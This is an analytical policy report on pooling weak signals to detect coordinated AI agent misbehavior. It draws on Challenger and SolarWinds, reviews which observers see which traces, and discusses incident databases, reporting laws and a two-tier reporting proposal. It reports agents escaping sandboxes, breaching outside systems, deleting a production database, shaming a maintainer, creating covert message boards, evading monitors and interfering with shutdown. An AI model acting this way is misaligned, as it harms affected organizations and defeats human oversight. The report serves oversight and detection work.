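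The American sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept a warning sign they see repeatedly. Her example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint sealed with rubber O-rings. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint had enough margin and recorded the risk as acceptable. When damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and so they gradually accepted more.

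The NASA records and interview transcripts behind *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) suggested that people had mostly followed the rules at each step, although Vaughan had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan describes warnings that looked mixed to people at NASA at the time, such as a damaged seal followed by several good flights. Other warnings looked weak, or were so frequent that they had become routine. Network scanning may also have seemed routine to the people who let OpenAI's test continue in June 2026.

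Normalization weakens a pooling system because staff will not report what they no longer find strange. If agents at a site often open stray accounts, staff there may have stopped seeing this as an anomaly by the third month. The system can address this by asking for specific observations, such as every account an agent opened outside its task, instead of "anything unusual". An outside analyst can then compare the site with other sites rather than with its own recent past.

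### Do the signals only look clear afterwards?

All three accounts have an obvious weakness because their writers already knew the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. Participants read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those also told that the British had won put it at 57% on average. In a further experiment, telling people to answer as if they did not know the outcome did not remove the effect.

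The way scholars choose their cases creates a second problem. Someone who starts from a disaster and works backward will find the warnings that came before it, but not the many similar warnings that no disaster followed. In the worked example, such a study can suggest the 30% but not the 10%. Without both numbers, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio or say whether the sign deserved attention.

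The objection is right that the signs were less obvious at the time than they look now. Wohlstetter made much the same point about Pearl Harbor, and we should distrust any claim that a competent officer would have seen the attack coming. The objection has less force against claims about where information went, because whether the Navy told the Army about the submarine does not depend on how clear the report seemed. It also applies less to Vaughan's study than to most, because the study follows the engineers' decisions flight by flight in documents they wrote before the accident. For pooling, the most useful evidence from a past case is what people wrote down, whom they told and why they stopped, all before anyone knew the outcome.

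### The SolarWinds compromise

The 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds offers some evidence of this kind. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that many companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Attackers got into the system that assembled Orion's updates and planted a backdoor, or hidden way in, in versions released between March and June. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded them. The US and UK governments later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023). Several organizations had noticed something before the public learned of the operation on December 13.

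**The US Justice Department** was probably the earliest of them. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in April 2023 that the department had noticed unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. It brought in the security firm Mandiant, and Microsoft also became involved. The investigators suspected a flaw in Orion and asked SolarWinds about it, but the company's engineers looked and found none. The discussions had stopped by July without an answer, and the department bought Orion in August. It told *Wired* that it had notified the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, at the time.

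In January 2021, the department publicly gave a later date, saying it had learned of "previously unknown malicious activity" on December 24, 2020 (Fortune, *Justice Department email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack*, 2021). The two dates can both be right, because the statement concerned access to about 3% of the department's email accounts. But a timeline based only on the statement would put the department's first sign seven months too late.

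The security firm **Volexity** came closest to the answer. In July 2020, it was investigating the theft of emails from a US think tank, where it had already dealt with two break-ins by the same attackers. According to Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), the investigators concluded that the think tank's Orion server was the likely source. They could not tell how the attackers had got into it, partly because restarts had wiped the evidence in the machines' memory. Volexity therefore felt it was "not in a position to report the circumstances" to SolarWinds. Its suspicion was correct and would have been valuable to anyone who knew about the Justice Department's server.

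**Palo Alto Networks**, another security company, caught someone trying to download an attack tool onto one of its Orion servers. Its software blocked the attempt, and its staff isolated the server and investigated. In a statement that December, Palo Alto Networks (2020) wrote that it had thought this was "an isolated incident". Because the defense had worked, it was easy to close the matter.

**SolarWinds** heard from more than one of these customers, so it could compare their reports, although nobody had planned for it to play that role. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that employees had noticed a resemblance between the government report and one from a cybersecurity firm in October 2020, but that one employee told the firm SolarWinds had seen nothing similar. No court has ruled on whether this is true. A judge dismissed most of the case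 in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025. SDNY Blog's *Securities Law Requiring Internal Accounting Controls Does Not Reach Cybersecurity Deficiencies* notes that the judge rejected the claims about what SolarWinds said after the attack became public because they relied on hindsight and speculation. Even if every employee acted in good faith, a product's maker is a poor choice as the only place to send suspicions about it, because the maker has a commercial interest in the answer. SolarWinds' engineers were also looking for a mistake in their code, but the attackers had tampered with the process that built it.

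### What joined the pieces

The discovery began with an alert that had a plausible innocent explanation. In late November 2020 FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant, saw that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This is common when popular new phones come out, according to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021). FireEye followed up anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new phone.

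The check took almost no effort, so it was worth making even though it was unlikely to find anything. The investigation that followed took far more. FireEye put about 100 people on the case and announced the break-in on December 8, still without knowing how the attackers had got in. After exhausting every other lead, the staff were left with the earliest trace of the attack, which was on an Orion server. They converted the server's software back into more than a million lines of low-level code and found the backdoor. "This was not the first place you'd look", Mandia said at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). FireEye informed SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings the next day.

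After that, two other companies quickly linked their earlier incidents to the attack. On December 14, Volexity announced that its July case matched, because the think tank's Orion server had looked up domain names on FireEye's list. Palo Alto Networks realized that its blocked download was part of the same operation. Their evidence had been available for months, but nobody knew which details to compare until FireEye published.

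Mandiant had reportedly helped to examine the Justice Department's server that summer, so it had two chances to find the answer. It succeeded only when it was itself the victim and had reason to keep looking after the usual leads ran out. No organization can investigate every odd login that thoroughly, so the discovery is weak evidence of how often such a search would succeed.

Three organizations had found unexplained activity on or around an Orion server, the first in May, the second in July and the third by the autumn. A clearing house that recorded the product involved could have matched the first two reports about five months before FireEye's announcement. Whether two or three such reports would have stood out depends on how often Orion customers found unexplained activity in a normal year, and nobody has published that rate. A product with so many users must produce a fair number of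 false leads.

Matching on internet addresses alone would probably have failed. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the attackers had used different addresses to control the backdoor at each victim. But the victims ran the same software, and their servers looked up some of the same domain names.

SolarWinds also shows that negative reports are nearly worthless when an attack affects few sites. According to the government count that Mandia cited, the attackers went further at only about 100 of the 18,000 organizations, or roughly 0.6%. If an anomaly shows up at 0.6% of sites during an attack, one site's report of finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.994. A hundred such reports would lower the odds by less than half, whereas 28 reports lowered them more than a thousandfold in the worked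 example. A clearing house therefore has to estimate how many sites the suspected scheme would touch before it gives weight to reports of finding nothing.

AI agents that coordinate without much concealment should be easier to connect than the SolarWinds intrusions were. One intelligence service directed the SolarWinds operation and took care to keep its victims' evidence from matching, whereas the agents on the German wiki used the same odd vocabulary everywhere they went. But SolarWinds' customers were at least looking for intruders, and they knew that unauthorized activity was a bad sign. A company that runs an agent expects it to log in, download files and contact other services all day, so the company has many more innocent explanations for suspicious activity.

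## Choosing the sources: who can see which signs

A clearing house can't ask every organization to report everything odd its agents do, so it has to choose whom to ask and what to ask for. The possible observers are developers, deployers, cloud and model-access providers, the outside services that agents touch, independent evaluators, and users who publish their conversations. None of them sees both what an agent was trying to do and everything it did to other people's systems.

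### What each observer sees

Developers hold the most revealing record of the agents they run themselves: each agent's instructions, its chain of thought and every tool it called. They see less of what their customers' agents do, and nothing when someone downloads a model and runs it privately. A monitor can alert a developer to a problem within minutes, but reviewing old logs can take months. OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, a spokesperson says the review is still unfinished and ranks cases by their severity and their effect on outsiders. It classes "spam-like activity" as lower-severity abuse. The German wiki's moderator took the agents' posts for spam, so a review in this order would probably reach posts like these late.

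Deployers know what they asked an agent to do, so they can best judge whether it strayed. They notice damage at once, as when a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). But a deployer may never notice that an agent opened an account it didn't need on a file-sharing site, because doing so breaks nothing. Bollinger and colleagues add that oversight weakens as agents prove useful, because operators check the output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. A deployer may therefore send fewer reports just as its agents take on more work.

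Cloud companies and companies that sell access to models over the internet can compare many customers at once. They might see that accounts at eight firms share a payment card or contact the same strange address. They rarely know what the agents are for, and they have commercial reasons not to look closely at customers who pay on time. Traffic and billing data could reveal a pattern within minutes if anyone looked for it, but Bollinger and colleagues observe that the companies that can see this data are not the ones now monitoring for AI safety risks.

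Outside services see the traces agents leave behind, which can be informative, but have little idea who sent the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents' requests at Vanderbilt University left their FBI crime-data queries and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. Agents edited the chemistry teacher's wiki from May to July, but the public learned of the edits only in September. Reports from such services depend on whether a person happens to look, and an automatic spam filter might have deleted the wiki edits before anyone read them.

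Independent evaluators can read whole transcripts, but only those that a developer shares, and usually after the event. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled for the group's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February to March 2026, shows the effect of access. It contains 44 incidents in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, where it judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and kept the most interesting. Companies shared two in confidence. The other 24 came from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is higher because it had described more incidents in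 enough detail, so the counts don't show how often each company's models misbehave.

METR also found that none of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list, and METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

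| Observer | Can see | Cannot see | How soon it can know | What biases its reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Instructions, reasoning and tool use of the agents it runs | Most effects inside other organizations; privately run copies of its models | Minutes with live monitoring, months when reviewing old logs | Commercial interest; severe cases come first |
| Deployer | The task and what the agent did in the business | Agents at other organizations | Minutes if something breaks, perhaps never if nothing does | Trust in useful agents; embarrassment; confidentiality |
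| Cloud or model-access provider | Traffic, accounts and payments across many customers | What the agents are supposed to be doing | Minutes, if anyone is looking | Focus on abuse of its own service; reluctance to expose customers |
| Outside service | Posts, uploads and requests | Who runs the agents, and why | Days to months | Whether a person reads the traces before a filter deletes them |
| Independent evaluator | Full transcripts of the runs it can access | Whatever the developer does not share | Usually weeks or months | Developers control access; evaluators select striking cases |
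| User who publishes transcripts | One conversation or work session in detail | Agents that work with no user watching | Minutes after noticing, if the user posts at once | Surprising cases and technically skilled users dominate |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public reports leave out an agent's chain of thought and browser history. A developer's logs, in turn, show little of what happened on someone else's server. A clearing house that can begin with only two kinds of source should probably choose developers and outside services, because each sees much of what the other misses. In July 2026, the strongest clue linking the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI was a server name that Hugging Face had found and OpenAI could recognize. Websites are harder to recruit than major developers because there are millions of them and only a few major developers. Cloud providers are much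 easier to recruit than websites. Which of these observers the law can compel to report is a separate question.

### Which traces are worth watching?

The most systematic attempt to rank the possible signs is the June 2026 study by Bollinger and colleagues, conducted through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. They examined how far outsiders could use public and semi-public information to detect an AI system beyond human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners in fields ranging from AI security to nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations.

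The study has two threat models. In "Power-Seeking Agent", an agent escapes from where it was running and acquires resources for itself. Bollinger and colleagues judged that this required abilities current systems had not fully demonstrated. In "Institutional Compromise", an organization deploys an agent legitimately, but it pursues its objective beyond the limits set for it. The researchers recommend watching for this first because existing systems can do it. Both models describe a single agent, and the study excludes cases where people direct AI systems to do harm, so the ratings below were not made with coordinated action in mind.

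| Observable trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Published transcripts of manipulative or disobedient AI behavior | High | High |
| Doing far more than a task needs, or using great skill for a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide how much a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies spreading between servers | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
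| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that suggest an institution is drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security practices before deployment | Medium | Medium |
| Infrastructure habits, such as preferred domains and quirks of language | Medium | Medium |
| Oddities in how a system reaches and carries out decisions | Medium | Medium |
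| Nonstop activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

Only published transcripts and excessive effort or skill rate high on both scales. The experts consistently endorsed excessive effort or skill, and a mild example would be the shipping company's agent that downloaded a package it did not need. The rating for transcripts calls for a little caution because Tommy Shaffer Shane, who leads the main project that collects them, was also the study's expert adviser.

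The interviewees had most confidence in watching traffic to model providers. The argument is that a growing share of a model's ability comes from inference, the computing it does while working on a task, and only a few cloud providers can supply inference for the most capable models. Every step of reasoning by an agent that uses such a model therefore has to pass through one of these providers. The agent can't avoid them the way it could abandon a message board, because it needs a model to work. Bollinger and colleagues call this chokepoint the most reliable detection point now available.

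The argument is good, but it has limits as a guide to sources. Bollinger and colleagues present their three preferred methods, including this one, as needing no cooperation from leading AI developers or national security agencies. They also write that cloud providers and sellers of model access can see the traffic. An organization can watch what leaves its own network, but an outsider would usually need a provider's help. Traffic to a model is also normal at a company that runs agents, so the useful sign is a call from a machine that should not be running one, and someone has to keep a list of the machines that should. Agents that run entirely on private hardware make no such calls, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders see less as agents move there. The method would also not have helped much in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running its own models and the agents'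 calls to them would have looked like part of the test.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that their frameworks "have not been validated against real-world incidents, because none have been confirmed". The study is dated June 23, 2026, when agents were already posting on the German wiki but nobody had publicly identified them. The wiki and Hugging Face cases now allow a rough check, and published transcripts, the trace at the top of the table, would have been little help. The agents were working through tests without customers, so no user had a transcript to share. Volunteers found more of the wiki agents' sites by searching for odd names and repeated phrases, which are closest to the language quirks that the study rates as medium. Public repositories would also have been useful, because OpenAI's agents created one on Hugging Face in May. Both cases involve the same developer, so they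 are reason to doubt the ranking but not enough to reverse it.

### How the Loss of Control Observatory finds its incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory. It searches the social network X for evidence of scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, and of related behavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe how they got from millions of posts to 698 incidents between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026:

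1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, included a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and had an image or a link to a shared conversation.
2. A fast, cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep borderline ones. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the posts and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, choosing the lower score when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
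4. Software and a manual review of 14 widely shared cases merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Most of these incidents barely qualified: 516 scored 5, and only one reached 8. In that one, an agent published a blog post shaming a maintainer of the software library matplotlib who had rejected its code.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Claude's agreement with their average score was 0.77. The higher figure doesn't show that Claude judges better than a person, because an average of two experts' scores is less noisy than either expert's score alone. Claude was also the best of nine models on the same posts, and selecting the top model this way tends to overstate how well it performs.

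The bigger problem is that genuine incidents are very rare in the stream. If Claude wrongly gave 0.2% of the other posts a score of 5 or more, about 365 of the 895 posts would be false positives, and a test on 52 posts is far too small to rule that out. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that fake screenshots, exaggerated claims and ordinary malfunctions may remain in the data.

For early warning, the posts that the Observatory discards may matter as much as the ones it keeps. In its scoring guide, a 3 is a "weak signal" and a 4 is a "weak-moderate signal", and both fall below the cutoff. That cutoff makes sense for a project that collects credible individual incidents, but a clearing house would want to know whether 50 people had posted the same weak signal in one week.

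Merging duplicates could also hide coordination. The software can combine posts made within 60 days of each other if they involve the same AI product and type of action and are worded similarly enough. Several accounts of one event would fit these criteria, but so might separate reports from several victims of one scheme. The Observatory therefore needs to keep the original posts available to anyone searching for coordination.

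The Observatory's counts have continued to rise. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026, including about 300 in July. Software developers posted most of them. The Observatory expects its figures to be too low, because someone has to notice the behavior, understand that it matters and be free to publish it. A hospital's IT staff would rarely be free to publish. The Observatory also removes incidents from experiments when it can identify them, which excludes most of what developers see in testing.

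### What the public databases hold

The Observatory's count looks similar to that of the AI Incident Database, where the newest entry in late September 2026 was incident 1,697. But the two collections overlap little. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their sample. Of the five entries at the top of the database's front page that month, two were about police officers who had used license-plate cameras to track partners, and one of these links to a news story from October 2022. The other three were about a medical note-taking tool that invented drug use, sexual deepfakes, and a knife attacker who had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. None of the five involved an AI agent acting on its own.

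This mix follows from the database's purpose. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe AI incidents as events that harm individuals and society. Most such events involve people misusing a tool or a tool making a mistake. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to classify the database's contents and placed only 2% of incidents before deployment. That would be about 30 cases from internal testing and other early stages combined.

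The OECD monitor is larger because software compiles it from media coverage. Globaïa, an organization that catalogues AI failures, puts the OECD monitor at over 14,000 entries and the AI Incident Database at over 5,000. The second figure is probably a count of news reports rather than incidents, since the database's incident numbers had not reached 1,700 by September. The OECD's entries also vary in size. One entry covers the Observatory's 300-plus incidents for July.

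The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is the only one of these limited to autonomous agents. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that it contains 30 incidents since 2022, including unauthorized deletions, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. Thirty incidents are too few to estimate a background rate.

### The episodes that stay inside companies

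Developers have far more material than any of these collections contains. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a September 26 report for Axios, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. In each incident, a model took steps an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites, creating message boards or trying to get around monitors.

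The count included both failed and successful attempts, from internal tests and real use. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes caused no known real-world harm. The public collections would be much larger if they used the same definition, so dividing their totals by the Axios figure wouldn't give a detection rate.

Mills explains that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces a large count. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, it would take about 1.3 million runs to produce 20,000 attempts, so the total of 20,000 probably includes a lot of other, more common behavior. A clearing house that received these episodes would also need to know the number and type of test runs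 they came from.

Even with those qualifications, the gap is large where it matters most for coordinated action. The Axios list includes creating a message board. If agents build one during an internal test and nobody is hurt, there is no user to post a transcript and no news story for a database to collect. Even if the Observatory found the case, it would exclude it as an experiment. An outside evaluator would learn of the board only if the developer shared the logs.

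## Setting what must be reported, how soon and with what protection

Companies will report their internal episodes to a clearing house only if the law requires it or they have good reason to. The law currently requires very few such reports. The main statutes in Europe and the United States cover the largest developers and, with one narrow exception, apply only after serious harm.

### What the four laws require

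Wei and Heim report that only China and the European Union had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. The table compares the EU's rule with the state laws, using the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

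| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No duty to report | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
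| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only the deception trigger requires no harm | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | As in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
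| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | As in California | State emergency agency and attorney general |

The states' reporting thresholds are high. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The theft of a frontier model's weights does not itself trigger a report unless it results in death or bodily injury. The duty to report also depends on the computing power used in training, so a capable model trained more efficiently can fall outside it. California and Illinois encourage reports about such models but do not require them.

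The exception is a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside a test designed to elicit it. An agent that quietly leaves notes for other agents would probably not qualify.

In the EU, the specific deadlines come from a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily. Signatories have 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They are asked for data on near misses only as supporting material in a report about a serious incident. Deployers have a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. But the EU has postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's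 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

What triggers a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a team that has not recognized the event as one has no deadline to meet. In New York and Illinois, the period starts earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. For high-risk systems in the EU, a reasonable likelihood that the AI caused the incident is enough, and Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a provider may file an incomplete report first. An early-warning system should also accept incomplete reports first, because the initial facts are often enough to match two reports.

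None of the four laws requires the recipient to compare reports from different companies and warn others. The state agencies may pass reports to other parts of government, and they will publish anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Yearly summaries come too late to warn anyone about a scheme that lasts a week. This gap is common. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

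New York's law may be the easiest to extend, because the new office can add reporting requirements by regulation where they would serve safety and transparency. It might therefore be able to require reports of less serious events without a new statute.

### How the rules have worked so far

According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test, and no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in state laws. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Fischer and Presta treat the accord as self-governance, and it does not replace a legal duty to report.

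OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU AI Office, although it may not have had to. The attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and the Commission guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents is not binding. OpenAI also filed a report on the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The same article points to another gap, which is that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research model. Much of the worst behavior has appeared in internal testing.

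By early December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fischer and Presta go further, writing that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also described the EU as investigating. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents at all, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports.

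### Why a threshold based on harm misses a scattered plan

None of these laws would have required a report during the hypothetical week described in the opening, because none of the five organizations is a frontier developer and none of the five events harmed anybody. The plan could be complete before any part of it had to be reported.

The problem remains even when the damage is large. Suppose agents cause $60 million of damage at each of 20 companies. The $1.2 billion total exceeds the states' threshold if it all comes from a single incident, but if there were 20 separate incidents, each falls far below it. The reporting duty would not clearly apply until someone recognized the connection, yet the reports are collected to find such connections.

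The EU's definition has no such figure and includes events that lead "indirectly" to harm, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems may narrow that in practice. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* objects that the draft assumes one agent, one occurrence and a simple chain of cause and effect, whereas serious risks can come from the accumulated effects of interactions between systems.

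The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a bank to add up incidents that share a root cause and report them if together they cross a threshold. But each bank adds up only its own incidents, so the rule would not connect one odd event at each of 20 banks.

### A framework for deciding what to escalate

The most detailed attempt to write better triggers for AI incidents comes from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, which also produced Bollinger and colleagues' study of observable traces. The framework, published in April 2026, is meant to decide when an incident needs an international response. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describe an assessment in eight steps:

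1. Establish whether AI was a cause, and with what confidence.
2. Check whether an exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. Escalate immediately if the incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control, even if no harm is confirmed.
4. Look for other incidents within a set period that share a root cause, and assess them together.
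5. Classify any harm and rate its severity on a five-level scale.
6. Ask whether containing the incident requires several countries to cooperate.
7. Ask whether irreversible damage in one country would affect others.
8. Ask whether a near miss exposed a weakness that others may share.

The steps end in a decision to escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied the steps to ten incidents and asked what evidence would have been available at each point. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One alert concerned the agent that published a post shaming a matplotlib maintainer. The other concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where researchers found an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens.

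Grouping raised the severity rating of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok. At the peak, users were producing about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at 2 or 3 for severity but the whole pattern at 4 or 5, which is enough to escalate. However, they report that the case did not reach level 4 in any one category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. The decision to escalate therefore depended partly on the assessors' judgment, and a company with reason to prefer a lower score might have given one.

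Gomez and Machado identify three designs in existing rules that can lead to under-detection:

- **Requiring confirmed harm.** The developer may see a model give dangerous help but never learn what someone did with it.
- **Judging each incident alone.** This misses harm that appears only in a pattern of events.
- **Using legal tests that nobody can apply quickly.** An engineer on call can't easily determine whether an event infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

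The stress-test paper adds a fourth, treating continuous problems as separate events. It proposes fixing this by setting a normal rate and reporting abnormal changes in it, which is close to what a clearing house would do with weak signals.

The test is limited because the team that designed the framework also chose the incidents and judged the results. Ten cases that were already known also can't show how many trivial events the steps would let through. Grouping by root cause could also miss a coordinated plan. In the invented week, an unneeded account and an idle server share no technical flaw, but a file containing an address connects them. Gomez and Machado acknowledge that finding patterns across companies would require shared definitions and agreements to exchange data.

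### What happens when companies choose when to tell

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

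These dates suggest that OpenAI took roughly two months to notice the breach and another month to report it. A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of the reporting delay, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner. That would have taken better monitoring, or a report from the portal's operators if they had noticed something odd.

Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside lab, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. This case is weaker evidence about early warning, since telling the public is different from telling the victims or a government. But a confidential clearing house could have received the information long before Google was ready to publish it.

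Early findings are often wrong, and a premature statement can mislead the victim or expose a flaw that others could exploit. These are good reasons for a company to keep its first report short and confidential, but not to hold it back.

The email to a public inbox also suggests that a company may not know whom to tell. New York and Illinois will require large developers to name contacts for inquiries from government. A clearing house would need a list of contacts for both those who send reports and those who receive them.

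### Reporting in two tiers

A single reporting threshold cannot serve both accountability and early warning. The clearing house misses weak signals if the threshold is high, but a low one brings the paperwork and legal exposure of a serious incident to every odd event. Two reporting tiers would avoid much of this conflict.

**Serious events** would require a report within 24 hours, even an incomplete one, with a fuller account within 15 days. The list would include:

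- death, injury or major damage;
- an agent entering another organization's systems without permission;
- theft of model weights;
- agents disabling their monitoring or continuing after someone tried to stop them.

The reporting deadline would run from when staff learned of the event, not from when they decided its legal category. Gomez and colleagues point to a precedent in the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report any case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

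**Listed behaviors** would require only a short form, also within 24 hours of someone noticing, whether or not the behavior caused harm. A first list might include agents that:

- communicate through a channel nobody set up for them;
- open accounts or use credentials that their task does not need;
- leave instructions or files for other agents on an outside service;
- start copies of themselves or other agents without permission;
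- try to avoid or alter their logs.

Many organizations could fill in most of the form automatically from their logs. The hospital in the invented week might send this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Opened an outside account its task did not need |
| Time, with source | 02:10 to 02:14 UTC, from the server log |
| Agent and model | Scheduling agent; model name and version |
| How noticed | Staff review of new accounts |
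| Indicators | Account name, file-sharing site, server address found in a file |
| Extent | One agent, one outside service |
| Amount of use | 1,000 to 5,000 agent tasks that week |
| What else was checked | All agent accounts for the past 30 days; no others found |
| Contact | A code that only the clearing house can link to the hospital |

The form has no questions about whether the event is serious or what caused it. Staff at one site have too little information to answer either question well, and asking would encourage them to explain the event away. The form also leaves out prompts, patient data and the agent's full reasoning, which the clearing house could request later if the report matched another.

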